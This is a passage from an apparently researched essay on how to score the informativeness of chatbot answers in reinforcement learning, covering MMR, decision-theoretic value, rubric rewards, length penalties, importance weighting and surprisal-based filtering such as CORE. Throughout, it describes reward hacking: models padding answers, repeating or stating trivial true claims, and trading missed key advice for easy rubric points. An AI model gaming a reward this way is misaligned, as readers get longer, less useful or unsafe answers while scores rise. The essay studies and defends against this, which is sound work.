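People who build search engines met the same problem with whole documents. Goffman (1964), in *On relevance as a measure*, argued that a document's relevance depends on the other documents the user has seen. The abstract of *An indirect method of information retrieval* (1968) similarly criticizes search systems that match each document separately against the query, because they ignore what the user already knows about the subject and how reading one document changes the relevance of the next.

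Goldstein and Carbonell illustrate this with a reporter researching airline disasters. The top result and the next thirty or so are all about the crash of TWA flight 800 near Long Island. They all match the query, so the results are perfect by the usual measure. But most repeat what the reporter has already read, and the reporter may well give up before reaching a different crash.

The remedy that Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed is to choose documents one at a time, each for its maximal marginal relevance (MMR). For each document D that the user hasn't yet seen, the system computes:

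score(D) = λ × similarity(D, query) − (1 − λ) × [highest similarity between D and any document already chosen]

The system shows the document with the highest score next. The weight λ ranges from 0, which ranks documents only by novelty, to 1, which gives the ordinary ranking by relevance. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the system has already shown one article about the TWA 800 crash. Another article about that crash has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.95 to the first article, so it scores 0.63 − 0.285 = 0.345. An article about a different crash has a similarity of 0.7 to the query and only 0.2 to the first article, so it scores 0.49 − 0.06 = 0.43 and comes next.

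In a test on twenty news articles about Brazil's foreign debt, two were duplicates. The ordinary ranking put them eighth and ninth. With λ at 0.7, one rose to sixth and the other fell to nineteenth.

The evidence that users benefit from MMR is thin. Five undergraduates tried MMR and ordinary ranking on nine search tasks, without being told how they differed, and four chose MMR for a final task. The fifth preferred ordinary ranking because it grouped similar stories together. Carbonell and Goldstein also report that their summariser, which applied the formula to sentences, produced the most useful summaries for given queries among 15 systems in a government-run evaluation, though they caution that the systems' summaries differed in length. In a separate check on single articles, changing the weight given to novelty did not significantly change the share of relevant sentences in a summary.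 The method seems most useful for long documents and collections of news stories, which contain more repetition.

MMR also only approximates marginal information. Goldstein and Carbonell say they knew of no way to measure new and relevant information directly, so they measured relevance and novelty separately and combined them. Their measure of similarity depends largely on shared words, and "It's platform 2" shares most of its words with "It's platform 3", which gives a different answer. The formula also includes only documents the system has chosen, so it can't account for what a user read about TWA 800 in yesterday's newspaper.

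### What the reader has to decide

How informative an answer is depends on the reader's question and knowledge. It also seems to depend on what the reader is trying to do, since that is why the delay is worth mentioning. According to *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003), people ask questions because they have a decision to make, and an answer is useful to the extent that it helps them make it.

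Suppose the station has two staircases, one to platforms 1 and 2 and the other to platforms 3 and 4, and taking the wrong one delays a traveller by 60 seconds. A traveller with no idea of the platform has an even chance of choosing wrongly, so their expected delay is 30 seconds. L reduces this to 0 because it identifies the right staircase. E leaves platforms 2 and 4, which are on different staircases, so the expected delay stays at 30 seconds. Yet E and L each remove 1 of the traveller's 2 bits of uncertainty about the platform.

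Van Rooy defines the utility value of a statement C as the difference between the best expected result after learning C and the best expected result before:

UV(C) = max EU(a, C) − max EU(a)

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, the average of its results weighted by their probabilities. EU(a, C) is the same average after the reader has learned C. "Max" means the reader chooses the best available action. For the traveller, L has a value of 0 − (−30) = 30 and E has a value of −30 − (−30) = 0.

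An older statistical measure, the value of sample information, compares the best action after learning C with the action the person would otherwise have taken. If the traveller would have taken the stairs to platforms 1 and 2 anyway, L has a value of 0 on this measure, because it doesn't change what they do. If they would have taken the other stairs, L has a value of 60. Van Rooy prefers the utility value because information can also matter by confirming a choice. The two measures agree when averaged over all the answers a question might receive, so the question "Is it 1–2 or 3–4?" is worth 30 seconds to this traveller on either measure.

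The utility value can be negative, which would make it awkward to use as a reward. Suppose a commuter gives platform 1 a probability of 0.8 and platforms 2 and 4 a probability of 0.1 each. If they take the stairs to platforms 1 and 2, they expect to lose 0.1 × 60 = 6 seconds. After reading E, they think platforms 2 and 4 are equally likely and expect to lose 30 seconds. E therefore has a value of −24, although it is true and corrected a false belief. The value is negative because the commuter had been too confident about their position, not because E made it worse.

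The right level of detail also depends on the decision the answer is meant to inform. In an example van Rooy takes from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, Jill says that she is in Helsinki. If she is about to step off a plane, a flight attendant would agree that she knows where she is, but if she is about to step out of a taxi, the driver would not. The reward that Cohen and colleagues used is always higher for the more specific of two correct answers, but on van Rooy's account the less specific answer can be better. If someone asks where you live and only needs to know the city, "Amsterdam" is as useful as "Amsterdam West" and takes less effort to process.

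The same applies to lists. A person who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper usually needs only one shop. Once they know that the station sells Italian newspapers, it makes no difference whether the palace does too. A claim counter would score the answer higher for each additional shop, even though the first was enough for the reader to decide where to go.

Van Rooy notes that the fall in uncertainty, measured in bits, is a special case of his utility value, for someone who cares only about finding the truth. The fall in uncertainty can be computed from the reader's prior, the question and the message, but the general utility value also requires a list of the reader's options and a number for how good or bad each result would be. It can even favour a reply that doesn't address the question. "Take the stairs on the left" would end the traveller's indecision without saying which platform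 the train leaves from. Van Rooy suggests also requiring that an answer be about the question, but he doesn't develop the idea.

### Comparisons that hold for every reader

Some comparisons of informativeness don't depend on the reader. If one statement implies another, the stronger one can't be more probable than the weaker one, whatever the reader believes. "Platform 2" implies "platform 1 or 2", so its surprisal is at least as high for every reader. The two surprisals are equal for a reader who has already ruled out platform 1.

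A stronger statement doesn't always help the reader more. Padding an answer can only raise its surprisal, because the padded answer, such as "Platform 2, and the café serves coffee", still implies the original, "Platform 2". A stronger statement can even leave a reader less certain. The commuter who was 80% sure of platform 1 had 0.92 bits of uncertainty. "It isn't platform 3" would have left this unchanged, because they had already ruled out platform 3. E, which is stronger, raises it to 1 bit.

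The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that some sources of information are at least as useful as others for every possible decision. In the version that Van Rooy states for questions with reliable answers, one question is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker if and only if its answer always tells you the answer to the other. A departure board that shows the exact platform is therefore at least as useful to any traveller as a sign that shows only the staircase. The general theorem also covers unreliable sources. One source is at least as useful as another to everyone if and only if you could imitate the second by adding random errors to the first one's reports.

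The "only if" limits how useful the theorem is to a developer. If neither question settles the other, each is more useful than the other for some decision. This is true of a sign that shows the staircase and a sign that shows whether the platform is odd or even. The staircase sign helps a traveller choosing between staircases. The odd-or-even sign would help a traveller at a station where the odd platforms are on the left of a footbridge and the even ones are on the right.

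Even with four platforms, most pairs of questions have no fixed order. Each question corresponds to one of the 15 ways to divide the platforms into groups, and its answer identifies the group. If all the platforms are in one group, the answer gives no information, and if each is in its own group, the answer identifies the platform. The other 13 questions form 78 pairs. The answer to one question always settles the other in only 18 of those pairs, which leaves 60 unranked.

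Blackwell's theorem implies that an answer that includes everything in another and adds more is at least as useful to every reader, but van Rooy notes that this assumes gathering information takes no time or effort. The theorem therefore can't identify padding, which does harm only by taking up the reader's time and attention. It would rank an answer followed by three pages about the café at least as high as the answer alone. The theorem also concerns the average value of a source before anyone knows what it will report, whereas a reward has to score a particular answer.

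### Whether a fixed score is good enough on average

The reversals show that a global measure must sometimes be wrong. A developer might still argue that a measure that is usually right is good enough, because training involves many thousands of answers. The developer also seldom knows which reader is asking.

Giving each reply to a question a fixed score, based on how much it would help a typical mix of readers, can make sense when a developer can't tell those readers apart. Suppose 80% of the travellers who ask about the platform already know that it is 1 or 2, and 20% know that it is 2 or 4. Matching the reply to the traveller would provide 1 bit each time. If the developer can't tell the travellers apart and has to choose between E and L, the best choice is always to send E, which provides 0.8 bits on average.

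However, such a score differs from a claim count. It gives E 0.8 and L 0.2, although each makes one claim, and the developer can calculate it only by considering what the likely readers know. The argument from averages therefore supports averaging over readers rather than ignoring them. It is an even weaker reason for ignoring the question, which the developer always has.

Training also changes the answers a model writes, so a measure that tracks usefulness well among answers written before training can track it badly among those written afterwards. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains padding. The padded answers would hardly affect the overall relationship between the number of claims and usefulness. But if they score higher, and each round of training multiplies the odds of padding by 1.5, more than half of the answers will contain padding after twelve rounds.

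The way GRPO compares answers can make this worse. Suppose a model has learned to answer the traveller correctly, and all four answers in a group name platform 2. If they contain 1, 1, 2 and 3 supported claims, the average is 1.75. The useful claim appears in every answer, so it doesn't affect which ones score above average. GRPO makes the answers with two and three claims more probable only because of their extra claims. As the model gets better at answering the question, differences in claim count increasingly reflect padding. How much this happens in practice is less certain, since the smaller re-run of Chen and colleagues' method found little sign that padding had increased.

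The same objection applies to any replacement. A score based on an estimate of what readers know will contain errors, and a model in training may learn to exploit those too. The E and L argument proves that a score computed from the text alone can't be right for everyone, but not that a developer can estimate the reader's knowledge well enough to do better. A poor estimate could be worse than a claim count. However, a model can exploit a claim count on any question just by adding true statements it is sure of, whereas to exploit a score that credits only what is new and useful to the reader, it has to find a mistake in the estimate of what the reader knows or wants.

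## The view that a checklist for each question is enough

A rubric takes account of the question but gives an answer the same score whoever reads it. There are good reasons to consider only the question. A rubric identifies the points an answer lacks, which a low claim count doesn't. A developer can read the rubric before training and delete a point that seems wrong. A rubric can also reflect what people who ask a given question usually need, and so average over readers. For the platform question, it might require the platform and list any delay as optional, although the traveller never asked about delays.

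Unlike claim counts, rubrics also don't reward answers for including extra facts. If four answers all name platform 2 and mention the delay, they cover the whole rubric and get the same score, however many other facts they contain, so GRPO doesn't favour the longest.

### How Wang and colleagues wrote and scored rubrics

Wang and colleagues tested this position in *From Refuse to Richness*, the 2026 paper in which rewards for accuracy alone made answers shorter. They used 4,000 training prompts, half of which came with a document the answer had to rely on. The other half were open requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

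Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each wrote a rubric for every prompt. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merged the two rubrics, removed duplicates, and kept at most 25 points. It marked a point as required if either of the first two models had. In a pilot with 75 questions, rubrics from these two models covered the content of answers by several other models. This suggests that the rubrics included most of what language models say in answer to a question, which may differ from what the people asking need to know.

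The coverage score gives priority to required points:

coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), if any required point is missing

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points), if none is missing

If a rubric has only required points, an answer that covers them all earns 0.8. If a rubric has five required points and four optional ones, an answer that covers all five required points earns 0.8, or 0.9 if it also covers two optional ones. An answer that misses one of the five earns 0.64, even if it covers every optional point.

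For the platform question, "It's platform 2" scores 0.8. Adding that the train is forty minutes late raises the score to 1, and adding that the café serves coffee leaves it at 0.8. The rubric separates the two longer replies, which a correction for length does not. But it gives the coffee reply the same score as the short one, and most travellers would rank the coffee reply lower.

### What models did when developers rewarded coverage

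Wang and colleagues compared five rewards. In the formulas below, G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, C is coverage, and F is the number of supported sentences. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise.

- Accuracy only: G
- Detail and relevance, adapted from Chen and colleagues' reward: G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × W
- Accuracy and rubric: 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C
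- Combined: 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × W
- Rubric only: C

They trained the Qwen and DeepSeek models on each reward and averaged the results over four sets of factual questions. "Supported" in the table is the share of answers in which every factual sentence had support, and "sentences" is the average number of factual sentences per answer.

| Reward | Qwen: supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: sentences | DeepSeek: supported | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: sentences |
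|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Accuracy only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy and rubric | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

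The reward for detail and relevance made Qwen's answers longer and raised average coverage across three of the four test sets from 0.48 to 0.55. Rewarding coverage directly helped more, raising that average to 0.65 with the combined reward and 0.71 with the rubric alone. Across all four sets, the reward for detail and relevance lowered average coverage from 0.459 to 0.418, and Wang and colleagues conclude that general measures of this kind can't identify the content a particular question calls for. But the fall comes entirely from the fourth set, biographies written without a source text. Coverage there was 0.39 for the untrained model and below 0.05 after training on any of the five rewards, which might reflect a difference in testing.

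With DeepSeek, the reward for detail and relevance failed to protect coverage. Coverage fell well below the untrained model's under both rewards without a rubric and rose under all three rewards with one. This holds whichever figures are right, but the exact values are uncertain because the paper's results for individual test sets imply that the "accuracy only" and "detail and relevance" rows should be swapped. Those results also imply 45% supported answers and a coverage of 0.44 for the combined reward.

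The researchers also tested the models on two kinds of task unlike the factual test sets. One was CL-bench, which tests how well a model learns from material supplied with a task and scores answers with its own checklists. The other was creative writing, for which GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

| Reward | Qwen: CL-bench | Qwen: writing win rate | DeepSeek: CL-bench | DeepSeek: writing win rate |
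|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Accuracy only | 9.0% | 10.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Detail and relevance | 13.1% | 20.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy and rubric | 13.5% | 18.0% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Combined | 13.6% | 29.2% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 15.9% | 37.6% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

The combined reward was the only one that improved both models over their untrained versions in supported answers, coverage and both new tasks. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 4.6% to 5.8% in DeepSeek's writing. Training on the rubric alone gave Qwen its best results on the new tasks, but more than nine in ten of its factual answers contained at least one unsupported sentence.

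### Why extra content still costs nothing

The coverage scores are probably too high for the models trained on rubrics. The same process produced the rubrics for training and testing, and the judging model followed the same instructions in both, so a model could have learned to write what that judge tends to accept. The creative-writing results avoid this problem because GPT-4.1 compared the answers without a checklist. However, GPT-4.1 may have favoured answers that merely looked richer, as GPT-4o did in Zou and colleagues' study of image questions.

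Training on the rubric alone increased Qwen's factual sentences by 125% but its coverage by only 19%, or 47% without the biographies. The model gained by writing more because an extra sentence can't lower coverage. If a rubric has ten required points and a sentence has a 2% chance of covering a missing one, adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.0016. The model therefore does slightly better by adding such sentences until every point is covered.

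The longer answers may also explain why so few were fully supported. If each of Qwen's sentences before training had the same, independent chance of being correct, that chance would have to be about 91% for 21.4% of 16-sentence answers to be free of error. At that rate, only about 3% of 36-sentence answers would be free of error. The figure for the trained model was 9.7%, so its individual sentences may have been no less reliable than before. Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the share of fully supported answers.

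Answers also grew longer during other rubric training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to meeting criteria that require something to be absent. The paper presents this as a correlation and doesn't claim that the rubrics caused the growth.

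One way to discourage padding is to combine the checklist with a length penalty. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a different team, did this in a method called RioRAG. For each question, a program retrieves web pages, and a language model extracts short factual statements from them and merges these into a checklist. The base score s is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. If the answer's length l exceeds an allowance l₀, the reward falls:

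reward = s × exp(−k × ((l − l₀)/τ)^m)

The settings k, τ and m control how steeply the score falls. With k = 0.1, τ = 100 words and m = 2, an answer 100 words over the allowance keeps 90% of its score, and one 200 words over keeps 67%.

RioRAG's training used 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for plain explanations. On a separate set of factual questions, the trained model's answers included 72.8% of the key facts. Without the length penalty, the figure was 56.2%, and answers grew longer during training while the reward barely changed. The RioRAG researchers call this reward hacking, though the extra length seems to have added very little reward. The result suggests that a length penalty can help a model cover more of a checklist, perhaps because it has to be more selective.

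A length penalty lowers the score as much for a useful sentence that the checklist omits as for an irrelevant one. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead assess each sentence. They point out that coverage measures recall, so it needs a matching measure of precision. They also cite a finding that about 90% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used set of training rubrics, require something to be present and only about 9% require something to be absent.

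Their reward, FORK, gives each rubric point one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that help to cover that point. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judging model sets for each answer. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines P with coverage C:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × C / (β² × P + C)

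Values of β above 1 give more weight to coverage, and values below 1 to precision. Suppose the rubric contains the platform and the delay. An answer names the platform in two sentences, mentions the delay in a third and describes the café in a fourth. The two platform sentences get 0.5 each, the delay sentence gets 1 and the café sentence gets 0. If every sentence is correct, precision is 3/4 with a threshold of 0.4 but 1/4 with a threshold of 0.6, because both platform sentences then fail even though the answer needs one of them.

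Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. When they rewarded coverage alone, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. With FORK, it preferred them 68.0% of the time. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the win rates were 22.1% with coverage alone and 74.1% with FORK. FORK achieved similar coverage with much shorter answers (2.6 times shorter in one comparison).

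So a reward based on a checklist can discourage padding, including repetition within an answer. But FORK defines a necessary sentence as one that contributes to the rubric. If the rubric's writer forgot the delay, a sentence about it would count as padding. The judging models were also less reliable on necessity than on factual correctness, and their judgements of necessity agreed only moderately with those of stronger models.

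### When easy points make up for a missing one

A model can score well on a rubric while answering badly in ways other than padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on other, physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should be easy to find.

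Shortening the answers by 42% left the score on the physician criteria unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the way rubric scores add up, which lets a model offset a missed decision by meeting several easy criteria. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

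They then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as advice that would delay urgent care. With this method, the score on the physician criteria reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model applied the criteria in all these tests, so the scores are not clinicians' judgements.

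The damage depends on the subject. One missing detail can make medical advice dangerous but rarely ruins a story. In writing tasks, two judging models that were given no rubric almost always chose the answers of the model trained on a standard rubric reward.

Under Wang and colleagues' coverage formula, optional points can't make up for a missing required one. But the formula still counts each required point separately and adds them up, which is the same mistake as adding up claims. If there are ten required points, an answer that misses the most important one scores only 0.08 lower than an answer that covers all ten and no optional points.

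### Weighting facts by importance

Several measures of factuality give more weight to facts that matter more for the question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of someone who asks how many planets the solar system has. An answer that wrongly says nine, followed by many correct details, gets nearly the same factual precision as one that says eight. Their VITAL measures use a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, then score only the vital ones. The distinction between vital and okay information comes from Ellen Voorhees's 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems.

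Wanner and colleagues collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a model change or remove the most important information in each. On questions with a single answer, making the key fact false lowered ordinary factual precision from 82.6% to 76.6%, while precision on vital claims fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Removing the key fact lowered coverage of all the reference facts from 27.7% to 19.1%, while coverage of the vital ones fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

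The labels helped much less with open-ended requests, such as those for a biography. Making a key fact false lowered precision on vital claims by 7.3 points and ordinary precision by 4.8. The labelling model marked an average of 11.3 claims per answer as vital, compared with 4.3 for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation, and they don't settle where numerical weights should come from.

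Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, get such weights by having a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1, then add them in adjustable proportions to get the fact's importance. An answer's recall is the total importance of the facts it covers divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

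Suppose the platform gets ratings of 5 and 5, the delay 4 and 4, and the café's coffee 2 and 1. With equal weights, their importance is 2, 1.5 and 0.25. "Platform 2" alone has a recall of 2/3.75, or 0.53. Adding the delay raises this to 0.93, while adding the coffee instead raises it to 0.60. The coffee counts for less, but a reply that mentions it still scores higher than the short one. Jafari and colleagues also allow facts below a chosen importance to be dropped, which would remove the coffee from the list. Their tests of six models suggest that models cover the most important facts more reliably than the full set.

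*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures a fact's importance by how many models mention it. Three strong models each answer the question, and a fact gets a weight of 4 if all three mention it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. To check the weighted scores, two people rated answers to 50 questions, and their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.70. The reported p-value of 0.036 is about what one would expect if the correlation was calculated from averages for the nine models tested, rather than from hundreds of individual answers. In that case, the check shows that the measure ranks models much as people do, but not that it can identify the better of two answers to the same question.

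Agreement between models may even favour facts that the reader already knows. If someone asks about a famous person, all three models will probably mention what the person is famous for. That fact gets the highest weight, but the reader may well have asked because they already knew it.

### The same score for every reader

Suppose two travellers ask which platform their train leaves from. One knows nothing about the train, and the other has read the departure board and wants to make sure. Both get the reply "It's platform 2, but it leaves forty minutes late today." If the checklist has the platform as a required point and the delay as an optional one, the reply scores 1 for both travellers, even though the first learns two facts and the second, who already knew them, gains only reassurance.

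The checklist can also give a higher score to the less informative reply. Suppose a third traveller saw the platform on an old notice and hasn't heard about the delay. "It's forty minutes late" would tell this traveller everything new, but it scores 0 under Wang and colleagues' formula because it omits the required point. "It's platform 2" scores 0.8, though it tells them nothing new. Making the delay a required point as well would only tie the two replies at 0.4. As with the replies about even-numbered platforms and platforms 1 and 2, no fixed pair of scores can be right for every traveller.

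A defender of rubrics can reply that it's safest to give everyone both facts, and that a rubric can reflect whatever the reader reveals when asking. If the traveller writes "I know it's platform 2, but is there anything else I should know?", the rubric for that prompt can require the answer to mention the delay and leave out the platform as a criterion.

The case for covering every point is weaker when the rubric is long. Suppose a rubric has 25 required points, and the reader already knows 20 of them but doesn't say so when asking. An answer that covers all 25 earns 0.8, and an answer with only the five new points earns 0.16. The reader learns the same five things from either answer, but has to read 20 familiar points as well in the longer one.

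## Surprisal as a replacement measure

If asked for a biography of the French footballer Adil Rami, a chatbot could write that he plays football, that football is his profession, and that he takes part in the sport of football. Each claim is true and easy to check, so the biography's factual precision is 100%. A biography that covers his clubs, his style of play and his charity work will probably contain a few mistakes and score lower.

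Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can learn this trick. As a defence, they proposed that a program weight each claim by its surprisal, which is high for claims that were improbable beforehand, so that obvious claims add nothing to the score. The paper was the first to judge an answer's claims by their surprisal, though the idea was inspired by earlier work on making chatbots' replies less generic.

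### Models that state the obvious

Jiang and colleagues wrote examples of two kinds of bad biography. The trivial kind contains statements that are true of nearly everyone, such as that Rami exists and has certain abilities. The repetitive kind rephrases one easy fact about twenty times. They had a language model write many more of each, then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 to produce such texts in response to an ordinary request for a biography.

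FActScore is a program that splits a biography into claims and looks for evidence in Wikipedia. It gave Mistral's normal biographies a factual precision of 54.0%, its trivial ones 83.0%, and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial biographies, so a high score required almost no knowledge. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, perhaps because a model has to produce a correct fact about someone before it can repeat it.

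Checking that claims are relevant doesn't prevent trivial claims from scoring well, because a claim like "Adil Rami exists" is relevant to a biography of Adil Rami. SAFE, which counts claims and discards irrelevant ones, gave Mistral's trivial biographies 84.8%.

### How CORE selects claims

CORE runs after an answer has been split into claims and before those claims are checked. It starts from a list of what Jiang and colleagues call bleached claims, which are statements that are true of almost anything in the domain. Their list for biographies has nine claims, including that the subject is a person, exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A developer can write the list by hand or ask a language model for one.

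The next step is to estimate how probable each claim in the answer is for someone who knows only the bleached claims, H. The weight of a claim c is its surprisal:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

The researchers trained a small language model to estimate how likely one sentence makes another. Its estimates were more stable when based on one bleached claim at a time than on the whole list, so CORE computes a weight from each single-claim estimate and keeps the lowest weight.

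Suppose that 1 person in 64 is a footballer and 1 in 1,024 is a French footballer. With logarithms to base 2, "Rami is a footballer" has a weight of 6 bits, "Rami is a French footballer" has 10, and "Rami exists" has 0. CORE then subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weight of "Rami exists" negative. A second model also looks for claims that follow from a bleached claim, and the researchers intend these to get no credit either. (The formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite effect, which is presumably a misprint.)

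CORE also identifies pairs of claims in which one implies the other. It can keep only one claim from each pair, because evidence for the stronger claim is also evidence for the weaker. For example, it can't keep both "Rami is a French footballer" and "Rami is a footballer", or two phrasings of the same fact.

The last step is to choose the best set. Each claim i gets a value xᵢ, which is 1 if CORE keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't. An integer program, a standard method for making many yes-or-no choices at once, finds the values that

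maximise Σ wᵢ · xᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse

The splitting step sometimes produces claims that the answer didn't make, so at least a set share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from. The ordinary checker then looks for evidence for the chosen claims only.

Suppose an answer states in ten ways that Rami is a footballer and then gets his birthplace wrong. Its ordinary precision is 91%. CORE keeps only one of the ten statements and the birthplace claim, so the precision falls to 50%.

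The weights also determine whether CORE keeps a compound claim or its parts. It keeps the compound when that is less probable than the product of the parts' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about how a coin landed and answers that it landed both heads and tails. Scored as two separate claims, the answer is half right and gets 50%. CORE keeps the compound claim because it is practically impossible, so the answer scores 0.

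However, CORE uses surprisal only to choose claims, and each chosen claim counts equally towards precision. For example, "Rami has eaten bread" isn't on the list of bleached claims. If its estimated probability is 0.95, its weight is 0.07 bits, so CORE keeps it unless the small deduction is larger than that. It then raises the precision as much as the name of his club would. A developer who wants surprising claims to count for more has to add up the weights of the supported claims.

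### How well CORE resisted the attack

The table gives the factual precision of Mistral's answers, first without CORE and then with it.

| Subject and checker | Normal answers | Trivial answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
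| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

Without CORE, both kinds of bad answer score higher than the normal ones in every row. With CORE, the normal answers always score higher, and most of them lose only a few points. The score for GPT-2's trivial biographies falls from 82.2% to 0.7%.

A second experiment tested padding more directly. The researchers took good biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences to the end. With FActScore alone, fewer than ten added sentences were enough for a corrupted biography to score higher than the original, but with CORE this never happened.

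These results show that CORE catches the attack it was designed for. The trivial training examples contain much the same claims as the bleached list (that a person exists, breathes, has abilities and is known to somebody), so the defence closely matched the attack. The researchers also trained the models before applying CORE, so the results don't show whether a model rewarded for its CORE score would find new ways to raise it. They acknowledge that other attacks might succeed.

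CORE overcounts information when claims partly overlap, because it measures each claim against the bleached list and not against the rest of the answer. Suppose 1 person in 128 was born in France, 1 in 128 is French, and 90% of those born there are French. "She was born in France" and "She is French" each have 7 bits of surprisal. Neither implies the other, so CORE keeps both, and adding their weights gives 14 bits. But a reader who already knows where she was born gets only 0.15 bits from learning her nationality, so the true total is 7.15 bits.

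### What later work kept and changed

Removing repetition is the simplest part of CORE to keep. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a scoring method that deletes duplicate claims before checking them, so that repetition can't inflate the score. Neither that method nor the training reward that Chen and colleagues published a year after CORE weights claims by surprisal.

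*Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with CORE, reports that language models give coarse probability estimates and favour a few common figures such as 10% and 75%. This is a serious problem for surprisal because the logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. A claim with a probability of 10% has 3.3 bits of surprisal and one with a probability of 0.1% has 10 bits, but a model that estimates 10% for both gives them the same weight. The researchers trained a model to spread its estimate over many narrow ranges of probability, then took the average to get a more fine-grained estimate.

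Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replaced the model's estimate with a count. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the things it could be about:

I(c) = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Alan Turing was born in London" therefore scores 0.39, and "Alan Turing was born in England" scores 0.28. "Alan Turing is a person" scores 0 because everyone on the list fits it. The formula rescales surprisal by dividing it by 23.6 bits, the amount needed to pick out one person from the whole list. Being born in London has 9.2 bits of surprisal, and 9.2/23.6 is 0.39.

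Goren and colleagues used this measure to study what a model should do with uncertain claims. They compared deleting such claims with making them vaguer, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a full date. For the same amount of retained information, the average error rate of the vaguer answers was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on a set of general factual requests. The measure suits this comparison because it gives partial credit for a vaguer claim. But it doesn't take the question into account, and the researchers don't recommend it as a universal definition. They say that summaries, medical answers and legal help would each need their own.

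The VITAL measures, from Wanner and colleagues, score claims by their importance to the question. Their paper, which shares two authors with CORE, describes CORE as a way of filtering claims. Importance labels can do some of the same filtering. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about a song begins with the claim that it is a song, and the labelling model marks that claim as less important. Ning and colleagues give more weight to facts that several models mention. These are usually the predictable facts, so the weights run roughly opposite to surprisal.

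### Surprising facts that nobody needs

Suppose a train operator has 10,000 trains, each with its own unit number. A traveller asks which platform to go to and hears "Your train is unit 4271." If all the numbers are equally likely, this reply has log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits of surprisal, while "Platform 2" has 2 bits. Counting supported claims would score the two replies equally, but a reward equal to the claims' total surprisal gives the unit number more than six times the score of the platform, even though the unit number is no use to the traveller.

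The most improbable details are often the least important. Serial numbers, exact times and middle names all have high surprisal. A model in training could learn to fill its answers with them. An entailment check wouldn't catch this, since none of these details implies another.

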